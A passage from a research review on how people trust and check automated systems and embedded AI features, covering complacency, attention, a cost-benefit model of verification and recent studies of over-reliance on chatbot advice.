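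Lyons warned that the sample was small and that others need to repeat the study. With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust in the reliable drones. The error was also mild. In the design Mator and Piper set out, the faulty drone lagged behind its formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot hadn't reported the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out, so the pilots always knew which drone had failed and had little reason for alarm.

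*The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), a master's thesis from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, tested whether distrust spreads between tasks that have little in common. Participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When the automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable, participants lost trust in that automation only. Atchley's attempts to repair their trust didn't work. A coding fault in another task, which involved dials, compromised the findings, so the thesis is at best weak evidence that distrust spreads less between unlike tasks.

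Lopez and colleagues tested a consumer product, a simulated smart home. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms, either with sliders or by handing the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked for the first 12 rounds. During the next 48, the living room assistant failed 40% of the time and announced each failure. After each stage, students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100.

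| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room, as the researchers had hoped. With one voice, they lost trust in the living room and gained it in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room coincided with changes in the others. But the gain is the reverse of the pull-down effect, and it may not have been a mistake. The other three rooms never failed, so students whose trust in them rose from about 46 to about 65 were becoming more accurate. Students with four voices still rated those rooms in the low 40s after 60 faultless rounds. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge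 that the one-voice group may have been calibrating its trust, though they think system-wide trust is likelier.

The students' behaviour gave weaker results than their ratings. They used the faulty assistant less and the reliable ones more, and the number of voices had no statistically significant effect on this. On average, use of the reliable rooms' automation rose from about 34% of rounds to 51% with one voice, but barely changed, from 36% to 35%, with four. Either the number of voices made no real difference or the experiment was too small to detect one.

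Wintersberger (2023), in *Team at Your Service*, tested a similar idea in cars by giving different systems in an automated car their own conversational agents, hoping that this would help drivers judge each system separately. The agents had no clear effect on trust ratings, how closely drivers monitored the car or how they drove. Drivers already distinguished between the systems well without them. But *Team at Your Service* also reports that drivers based their general trust ratings mainly on the system that drove the car. If the same is true of software, how much someone says they trust their word processor may depend mostly on the function that matters most to them.

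### What makes distrust spread

Similar tasks seem to encourage system-wide trust. Distrust spread between the gauges, which all did the same job. Atchley's tasks differed from one another, as did the functions in Ebinger and colleagues' cars, and people rated them differently. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because distrust didn't spread between the pilots' drones, which were nearly interchangeable. It also spread between the devices on the imagined flight, which had almost nothing in common.

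Some of these exceptions may arise because people know more about some parts than others. The pilots watched every drone, but the imaginary passengers had seen nothing of the landing gear and could judge it only by the masks. It makes sense for people to judge a part by its surroundings when they have no experience of it. This would also reconcile component-specific trust with Stewart's trust transfer theory, which is about the trust people have before they try something. Someone might judge a new AI feature by its host product in the first week and by its own record six months later.

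Information and feedback didn't stop distrust from spreading between the gauges, so knowledge isn't always enough for people to judge each aid separately. Lopez and colleagues suggest that freedom also matters. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a hard task or a second task, which may have left them no time to judge the aids individually. The students in the smart home study could work at their own pace. But Rice and Geels gave their participants only the gauges to watch and still found system-wide trust, so it doesn't require a second task.

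Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which distrust spread as much among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape as among four matching ones. Together with the results from the pilots, this suggests a distinctive icon or coloured border around an AI feature may not be enough to make people judge it separately. Separate voices did change the students' ratings, perhaps because a voice suggests a separate agent, but they didn't help Wintersberger's drivers.

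Long experience may be the most important condition, but it is the least tested. Lee and Moray's participants returned over several days, and the pilots had years of flying behind them, but most of the students in the other experiments had less than an hour with the system. Lopez and colleagues point out that nobody has tested how trust in the parts of a system changes with long exposure. The kind of experience also matters. Reviewing research on driving automation, Kraus, Payre and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met as well as by distance driven. For example, a user who has asked an AI feature to summarise 500 short emails has learned little about how it handles a long contract.

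### Spreading distrust and spreading trust

Nearly all of these experiments gave people several automated parts at once, made one part fail and measured what happened to trust in the others. They are often taken as evidence on whether trust in a product carries over to its new AI feature, but that worry concerns a product that has worked for years and then gains a less reliable part. None of the experiments above matched this situation by adding the unreliable part late and measuring how much people trusted it at first.

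Trust and distrust could easily spread through a product at different rates. Rice and colleagues and Mehta and Rice both linked spreading distrust to negative emotion, and a sudden failure is upsetting in a way that years of correct totals are not. So distrust might spread quickly while trust spreads slowly or not at all. Trust might also spread more readily than distrust, because a user who hasn't yet seen a failure has nothing to be upset about and may assume that the new part is like the old ones.

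Keller and Rice's finding comes closest to evidence that trust spreads from one part of a system to another, since a person with one estimate for the whole system must be overrating its worst part. Lopez and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The living room assistant was right 60% of the time, yet students rated their trust in it at 21 or 24 out of 100. Trust ratings don't measure the percentage of correct answers, but ratings that low give no sign that the perfect assistants in the other three rooms raised trust in it.

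The assistant also told the students each time it failed, an advantage that users of AI features lack. Suppose an AI feature is wrong in one use out of ten and a user checks one output in ten, chosen at random. If a check always reveals an error, the user will catch one about once in every 100 uses. Someone who uses the feature five times a week would take 20 weeks on average to notice a first failure. Even a user willing to judge the feature on its own record would therefore have little evidence to go on.

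### Features that people may not notice

Users must also know that an AI feature exists to judge it separately. In *The AI Invisibility Effect*, Kraishan (2026) examined 1,484,633 reviews of 422 mobile apps, written between January 2024 and January 2025. Although 47.4% of the apps had AI features, only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concludes that AI features often work without users being aware of them.

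The gap between those two figures exaggerates the problem. The 47.4% comes from how Kraishan built the sample, which paired 200 apps that had AI features with 222 similar apps that did not, and nobody would expect reviews of the 222 to mention AI. A better figure is the 23.7% of reviews that mentioned AI among the apps that had it, compared with 0.8% among the others. About three-quarters of the reviews of AI apps still did not mention it.

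Reviewers who don't mention an app's AI may still know about it. People write reviews to complain about prices, adverts and crashes, and most reviews probably don't mention most of an app's features. Kraishan accepts that reviewers may have been unaware of the AI, may not have thought of the feature as AI, or may have found it irrelevant to their opinion. Kraishan's search for 74 words and phrases could also miss a complaint about "the new summaries" and count a review that called an app "smart". The AI features included recommendation algorithms as well as generative tools, and few people would think to mention the AI that orders a list of videos.

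Kraishan goes further and argues that AI lowers ratings only when people notice it. Apps with AI had lower average ratings than apps without it (3.28 out of 5, compared with 3.87), but they rated about 0.4 points higher once Kraishan adjusted for AI mentions and other factors. This doesn't support the explanation, because adjusting for AI mentions alone only shrank the gap from 0.59 to 0.48. The reversal appeared after Kraishan added other controls, such as review length and the number of reviews. The paper's ratings by category also conflict with its overall averages. Weighted by the number of reviews, they imply about 3.7 for apps with AI and 3.3 for those without, the opposite ranking. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how people react when they notice AI.

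The share of reviewers who mention AI is more useful, as a rough minimum for how many know about the feature. About a quarter of the people who reviewed AI apps mentioned AI, and the monthly share of all reviews that did so rose from 8.3% to 14.7% over the year, so awareness may be growing. The data don't show how many of the other reviewers knew about the feature. Those who didn't know couldn't judge it separately, and may blame the whole app for a mistake in an AI-written summary.

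## The view that effort and attention matter more than trust

According to the third view, people miss a system's errors mainly because they lack the time and attention to check, and how much they trust the system matters less. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where researchers could count the failures that people caught and missed.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

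Bainbridge (1983), a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, described how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is hard because operators get little practice running the process by hand, yet must step in when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the operator of an automated plant may need more skill and training than before automation.

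Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), which borrows her paper's title, applies the point to drivers who must take control of a self-driving car in an emergency. This limit has nothing to do with trust, since an operator who thought the machine was badly made would lose concentration too.

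Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first evidence of how complacency affects performance. They asked 40 people to operate a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

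For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine detected its failures much less often than those with the variable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

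The result for monitoring alone is the best support for the third view. If people had missed failures simply because they trusted the routine, they should also have missed them when they had nothing else to do. The result is only weak evidence against Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for long, because the sessions lasted half an hour and the routine failed often enough for the researchers to measure detection, so the participants had something to find.

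The difference between the constant and variable routines is harder to interpret. A routine that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep watching it, but it probably also lowers their trust, so either attention or trust could explain why they caught more of its failures.

Office software is closer to the condition in which people did badly. People rarely open a spreadsheet just to monitor it, and functions such as SUM have been constantly reliable. An AI function's reliability varies from one request to the next, which might keep users alert, but only if they notice some of the failures.

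### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and built a model in which attention links complacency to automation bias. Suppose a clerk uses an AI feature to copy the totals from supplier invoices into a spreadsheet. The clerk starts with some tendency to be complacent, which depends on how reliable and consistent the feature has been and on the clerk's personality, attitude to technology and trust in the feature. This tendency does no harm until the situation brings it out, typically when other tasks compete for the clerk's attention.

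On a busy afternoon, the clerk's attention moves from the invoices to other work. They may open fewer invoices, or open them all but take in less. Either way, they lose track of whether the spreadsheet matches the invoices. This usually has no consequences, because most of the totals are right. When one is wrong, the clerk either fails to notice, which is an omission error, or acts on the wrong total and overpays a supplier, which is a commission error.

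Each afternoon of light checking that ends well makes light checking seem safe, so the clerk checks even less the next time. Other researchers call this learned carelessness. A failure that the clerk notices has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

Railway workers near Doncaster in England showed the same pattern in 2015. Aerossurance's *Complacency* recounts that a team walked back along a line without having trains stopped, and nothing happened. After lunch they assumed it was safe to do so again, and had a near miss with a train. The team agreed that complacency had played a part.

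In this model, trust is one of several factors that make a person prone to complacency, but it leads to errors only by drawing attention away. The review found that both experts and beginners become complacent, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. So just telling the clerk that the feature makes mistakes may not help much when the clerk is busy.

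Complacency may not even require a change of attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulated operator, a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect and the difference in complacency between constant and variable reliability. This suggests that ordinary learning could produce complacency in people too, although a model can reproduce a pattern without being the right explanation for it.

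### When checking rarely is sensible

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. An operator with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and will miss some failures even if they divide it in the best possible way.

If an instrument's warning light stays on for 30 seconds after a fault and the operator glances at it every two minutes, they will catch only one fault in four. But if that instrument develops a fault once a year while others need constant attention, checking it every two minutes may already be too often. An investigator who looks only at a missed fault will think the operator was careless.

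The objection is also about blame. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. According to SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, proving complacency requires knowing how often the operator should have looked and showing that the operator looked less often. The entry describes the right rate as so hard to define that complacency may be impossible to prove.

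*The danger of losing situation awareness* makes a related criticism of Parasuraman and Manzey's model, arguing that it is circular. Investigators say that an operator lost track of the situation because of complacency, but their only evidence of complacency is that the operator lost track of the situation. This criticism is fair for many accident reports, which have only the accident as evidence, but it is weaker against an experiment that records where people look.

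One response to Moray and Inagaki is to calculate the best way of dividing attention and compare people's monitoring with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by this standard, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, perhaps because they were learning the task, whereas complacent people should get worse as they learn to rely on the machine. The conclusion depends on the penalties the model assigns, but the analysis shows that poor monitoring can have a cause other than complacency.

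### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, answered the objection by working out exactly what people needed to check. Participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which ran by itself until a fault such as a leaking valve set off an alarm. They then had to identify the fault and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared, about twice a minute.

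Three groups of 14 participants had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group of 14 worked without one. One version of the aid only gave the diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the actions once the participant agreed.

To check a diagnosis, participants had to click on a reading, which then appeared for 10 seconds, so the researchers had a record of every check. They also knew which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, the next hardest needed three or four, and the most complex needed two readings and two test adjustments to the system.

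The participants were engineering students who had completed a four-and-a-half-hour training session and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Until then, the aid had raised the share of correct diagnoses to about 100%, from between 81% and 86% when the same groups worked by hand. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly in how many people they misled.

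Records of what participants checked give some support to Moray and Inagaki. While the aid was working, participants looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this share stayed stable over two hours. They cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues describe as learning to check efficiently. Someone who counted only total checks would have seen a decline and might have called it complacency.

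Effort made a small difference. People completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the next hardest and 91.1% for the most complex. The group whose aid carried out the repairs did the least checking on the most complex faults, mostly because they looked at the readings but skipped the test adjustments. Each group had only 14 people, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but the direction fits the third view.

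Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show it was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

Skipped checks explain only 7 of the 18 errors. The other 11 people made the effort to look but apparently did not pay attention to what they saw. They were over-reliant, but they weren't complacent by SKYbrary's definition, since they had looked as often as they should.

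Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what people had taken in before judging the aid's advice. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and the participant then had to report which readings they had looked at and what the readings showed. The researchers concluded that people can follow wrong advice because they check too little, look without taking anything in, or see the contradiction and side with the aid anyway. Only the third explanation clearly involves trusting the aid over the evidence.

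Trust may still affect effort and attention. Someone who expects a diagnosis to be right has less reason to read the numbers carefully. The first experiment did not measure participants' expectations, so its results do not show why attention failed.

People can also become more attentive to one kind of automation failure but not another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms became more watchful about alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a user who finds an invented quotation in an AI summary might start checking quotations but still not look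 for omissions.

### The decision to check

In everyday software nobody has worked out which checks are necessary, so users have to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Aerossurance describes a 2012 conference paper by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones in which operators similarly weigh the lighter workload of monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail. A simple formula makes the comparison exact.

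Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the effort of checking, with L and c both measured in minutes of work.

A user who doesn't check loses L whenever the output is wrong, so the average loss is p × L. A user who checks always pays c, and still loses L when the output is wrong and the check fails to find the error, so the average loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

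p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose an AI function in a spreadsheet is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and a check takes 2 minutes (c = 2) and finds 80% of the errors (d = 0.8). If the function is sorting customer comments for an internal meeting and a mistake would take 30 minutes to fix, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes. That is less than the 2 minutes it takes, so the user should skip the check.

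If the same function extracts a price from a supplier's letter for a bid, and a mistake would lose the user 50 hours, checking prevents an average loss of 2 hours, so it is clearly worthwhile.

The formula supports Moray and Inagaki because a user who skips the check on the customer comments makes the right decision, even though they will accept every error the function makes there. The measure used for the table of 200 suggestions would count this as 100% over-reliance. A high rate of over-reliance on trivial outputs may therefore be harmless. Studies that count accepted errors without considering how much harm each would do can't distinguish this user from a careless one.

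On this view, errors can also get through when nobody's trust is misplaced. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a 40-page report to avoid reading it, and the only way to check the summary is to read the report, which takes 80 minutes. With the same 5% error rate and the same chance of finding an error, the check is worth doing only if a mistake would lose the user more than 80 ÷ 0.04 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. A user who knows precisely how often the feature fails would still be right to accept most summaries without checking them.

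Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on what else the user could be doing. In the flight simulator, people who only had to monitor the automation had no other task to neglect, so nearly every check was worth making. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, each check took attention away from those tasks. This would explain why the complacency effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task.

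### When a borrowed error rate matters

The calculation so far assumes that the user knows the true error rate. If trust transfers from the host product, as the first view claims, the user will instead use the spreadsheet's error rate. Suppose they believe that 1 output in 2,000 is wrong (p = 0.0005) because that is about how often they think the rest of the spreadsheet fails. The table shows the average loss, in minutes, that they would expect a 2-minute check to prevent.

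| Loss if an error gets through | True error rate (0.05) | Borrowed error rate (0.0005) | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 0.012 | Skip either way |
| 3,000 minutes | 120 | 1.2 | Check becomes skip |
| 300,000 minutes | 12,000 | 120 | Check either way |

The user misjudges the error rate by a factor of 100 in every row, but this changes what they do only in the middle one. They would skip checking the customer comments even if they knew the true rate. At the other extreme, the loss from an error would exceed two years of one person's work, so they would check despite misjudging the rate.

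Only the bid is a problem. Without a check, the user loses an average of 150 minutes to the function's errors each time. With one, the user loses an average of 32 minutes, 2 to the check and 30 to the errors it misses. A user who assumes the function has the same error rate as the spreadsheet and skips the check saves 2 minutes but loses an average of 120 more to errors.

With these figures, a user who knows the true error rate should check whenever a mistake would lose them more than 50 minutes. A user who assumes the spreadsheet's error rate will not check unless a mistake would lose them more than 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. Trust in the host product therefore changes decisions only when the loss is between those two amounts, a range that includes a lot of ordinary office work. A smaller misjudgement might do no harm. A user who thought that 1 output in 1,000 was wrong, which is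 still 50 times too optimistic, would expect a check on the bid to prevent 2.4 minutes of loss and would narrowly decide to check.

This is how the first and third views can both be right. The third explains why people weigh the value of a check against the effort it takes, and the first explains why they might use the wrong error rate when they do. If checking took no effort, a borrowed error rate would do no harm, because any chance of an error would justify a check. The more effort a check takes, the smaller the misjudgement needed to make someone skip it.

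The formula describes what a careful person should do, but few people do this arithmetic as they work. They are more likely to form habits from experience, which can mislead them even if they start with the right idea. The function has a 5% error rate and a check has an 80% chance of catching each error, so someone who checks 20 outputs has a 44% chance of finding no errors. They might reasonably start to think that checking is a waste of time, even though it is still worth doing.

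Users can also misjudge the other quantities. In the life-support experiment, 11 people made a full check, opening every necessary reading, and still followed the wrong diagnosis. At most 24 others made a full check that worked, so d was at most 24 out of 35, or 69%, for trained people with the decisive evidence on the screen. A tired user who skims a document might have a much lower chance of finding an error, and may not realise it.

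The loss is just as easy to misjudge, because it often falls on someone else. If the person preparing the bid would only have to spend 10 minutes explaining a mistake, checking saves them just 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes on average. They may then skip a check that would save their employer two hours on average, even if they know exactly how unreliable the AI function is. Aerossurance's quotation about blame applies here too, because an employer that allows no time for checking makes skipping it the sensible choice.

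A skipped check alone therefore doesn't show whether the user misjudged the error rate or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. One way to find out is to tell the user the true rate. With the bid, someone who had assumed the AI feature was as reliable as the rest of the spreadsheet should start checking, while someone who was short of time or didn't bear the loss would carry on as before. With the customer comments, knowing the rate should make no difference. In experiments with chatbots, researchers can vary what people believe about a system separately from the errors it makes, which allows a more direct test of how much trust matters.

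## Whether trust decides how many wrong answers people accept

One experiment could distinguish between the three views. It would give 400 people the same 40 AI summaries of long documents, 8 of them wrong, and count how many of the 8 each person accepts. Half would see the summaries in a word processor they have used for years, and half in an equally polished program they have never heard of. In each half, some could check a sentence by clicking on it to see the passage it came from, while the rest would have to search the document themselves.

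If trust carries over from the host product, people will accept more wrong summaries in the word processor. If people judge the AI feature separately, any gap between the two programs should close once they have seen the feature make mistakes. If effort and attention matter more than trust, the choice of program should make little difference, and people who have to search the document to check a summary should accept more errors than people who can click.

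| Comparison | Trust carries over | People judge the feature separately | Effort and attention matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar or unknown program, at first | More errors accepted in the familiar one | Possibly more in the familiar one | No difference |
| Familiar or unknown program, after visible errors | No clear prediction | No difference | No difference |
| Slow or easy checking | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | More errors accepted when checking is slow |

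A combination of the views could also be right, as in the example of the bid. The word processor would then mislead people mainly when they have to search the document.

Researchers running the experiment should also ask people how much they trust the summaries before they read any, because the word processor might raise trust without making anyone accept more errors. After each summary, they should tell some participants whether it was right. People who never notice a mistake have no reason to change their minds, so a lasting gap among them wouldn't be evidence against the view that people judge the feature separately.

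None of the studies below compares a familiar host product with an unknown one, and most put a chatbot or a simulated assistant in a survey page. They show how often people accept wrong answers outside a familiar product, and how much trust, experience of errors and easier checking change that rate.

### Over-reliance without a familiar product

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the survey page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

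Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. So over-reliance can be high without a familiar host product. A familiar product could still increase it, though not by much when it is already near 80%. Participants may also have trusted the chatbot because they used similar ones elsewhere, which would be trust transfer from a different source.

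The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The group working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, and many of their mistakes were presumably the same obvious ones. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was correct, but only 31.5% where it was wrong, about 14 points below the group working alone. That 14-point drop is an average that includes questions on which people never opened the chat. If they did as well on those as the group working alone, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they consulted the chatbot.

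Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% in the group working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro in which access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. If the "I don't know" and accuracy figures cover the same answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%, and the drop in "I don't know" accounts for 41 of those 59 points.

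According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, the researchers built the tests around questions that AI models usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in the film *Bend It Like Beckham*. The figures therefore don't estimate how often AI misleads people in general. They do show that some people who accepted a wrong answer would otherwise have given none, a harm that a simple count of accepted errors can miss. An AI feature that always fills the cell or drafts the paragraph could likewise lead someone to accept a wrong entry where they would have left a blank.

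### Trust and the next answer

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured each participant's trust in an AI after each of 30 problems. For each problem, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which answer was right, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. Some participants answered school science questions with two options, while others, who were doctors, chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control how often it was right, which was 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another that overstated its confidence.

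The researchers then looked at the problems on which the person and the AI had initially disagreed. The more a person had trusted the AI after the previous problem, the more often they switched to its answer. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

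The 26% is much lower than Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, but the doctors, unlike most users of embedded features, had committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's.

In this first study, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups. These figures probably make trust look more decisive than it is. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions made at each trust level and correlated the averages, which smooths out the differences between individual decisions. They also didn't assign trust at random. A doctor who feels out of their depth might both trust the AI more and switch more easily, in which case self-doubt would explain part of the link.

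Shaw and Nave found a similar link. In their first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. The ability to spot a wrong answer seems to have mattered about as much as trust. Participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the rating.

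### Changing the assistant when trust is too high

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether an assistant could reduce people's errors by responding to how much they trusted it. Whenever trust rose above 8 out of 10, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and the accuracy of people's final answers rose by 8% to 20%. Whenever trust fell below 5, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer, and under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%.

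Giving reasons for doubt with every answer helped less. On the science questions with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they saw reasons for doubt every time than when they never saw them. The researchers suggest that people stop reading the reasons closely.

Most of these tests used the simulated AI, with only 20 or 30 people in each group. A later test used a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and again adjusted the replies to the person's trust. With the adjustments, over-reliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% without them, and under-reliance at low trust was 44.4%, compared with 65.1%.

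The most revealing change added a delay but no information. When trust was high, the assistant gave its answer, asked people to consider it carefully and made them wait 10 seconds before deciding. On the science questions, this reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. If the pause alone had this effect, people could probably already spot the errors, and high trust had led them to decide too quickly. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which trust leads to errors by drawing attention away. But the request to think carefully may also have hinted that the answer was doubtful, so the wait might not explain the whole effect.

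The method would be hard to use in ordinary software, which doesn't measure how much its users trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions, including how often the AI had been right, but their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the ratings people gave.

### Whether people learn from the assistant's mistakes

A stronger test of cause and effect is to change people's trust and see whether they accept more errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by randomly giving assistants good or bad records. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an AI assistant on five of them. On the first four, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the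 wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence.

Half the students learned the right answer after each question. The researchers also had some students chat with the assistant and showed others only a single line of advice saying which answer was correct. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

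| | Chat, always right before | Chat, always wrong before | One line, always right before | One line, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the right answer each time | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers judged the assistant by its own record, as the separate-judgement view predicts. Students who didn't learn them were no less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong all four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

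The most relevant result for embedded features is that 67% of the students who had watched the assistant get four answers right then gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. Because the researchers assigned the assistant's records at random, this is good evidence that a reliable record makes people accept more errors. A spreadsheet's ordinary functions have a far longer record. But the students had seen this assistant succeed, whereas trust transfer would require people to trust a new assistant because something else had worked.

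People can also follow an assistant they rate poorly. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each question, and those whose assistant had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. It still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, compared with about 40% who might have switched by chance. This is partly because the researchers had picked questions the students were unsure about, and someone who has no idea of the answer may take advice from a poor source.

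The second experiment, which gave no feedback, showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Students rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a 7-point scale), but on the last question they followed the two almost equally often (89% and 90%).

Jones and colleagues also found that people didn't need time to start trusting an AI assistant. In their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, while human advisers persuaded 50%. The researchers had described both only as "an advisor", though nearly everyone who talked to the AI later identified it correctly. Trust seems to start high and fall when people learn of mistakes. If so, the host product's reputation would matter less in the first week than trust transfer theory suggests, because people might accept much of what any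 fluent AI tells them.

These assistants had instructions to be persuasive, even when that meant giving false information, whereas most embedded features don't argue with their users. A number in a spreadsheet cell is closer to the single line of advice, which changed far fewer minds. A drafted paragraph or summary falls in between, since it can sound convincing but doesn't answer objections. The records were also extreme, and an ordinary feature would give its users fewer mistakes to learn from.

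### When checking is one click away

If people don't check answers because it takes effort, an easy way to check should help. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, which was right for half of the questions, and a button that opened Google results for the question. People could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

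Most people either always checked or never did. 82 people visited at least one web page that wasn't an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 never visited one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have checked with other AI tools, but many seem to have been less selective than they believed.

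People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check answers on ordinary web pages. An increase of one standard deviation in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, even after accounting for how many pages people had opened. So trust probably affected how people weighed what they found as well as whether they looked. The researchers measured trust at the end of the survey, but participants hadn't learned which answers were right, so their results on the task are unlikely to have changed their trust much.

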